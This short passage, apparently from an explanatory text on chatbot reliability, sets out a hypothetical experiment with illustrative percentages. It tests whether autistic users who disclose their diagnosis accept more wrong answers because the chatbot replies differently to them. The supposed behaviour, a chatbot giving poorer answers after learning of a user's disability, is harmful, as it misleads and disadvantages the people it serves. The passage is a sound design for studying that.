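Researchers could separate this effect from differences between people by saving the replies that autistic and non-autistic people receive, then showing both sets to both groups. Suppose that in ordinary use, non-autistic people accept 30% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and autistic people who disclose their diagnosis accept 40%. If both groups accepted 30% of the wrong answers in the ordinary replies and 40% of those in the replies written after a disclosure, the gap would come entirely from the chatbot's replies. If autistic people accepted 40% and non-autistic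 people 30% whichever replies they read, the gap would come from how the two groups judge answers or what they already know about the subject.
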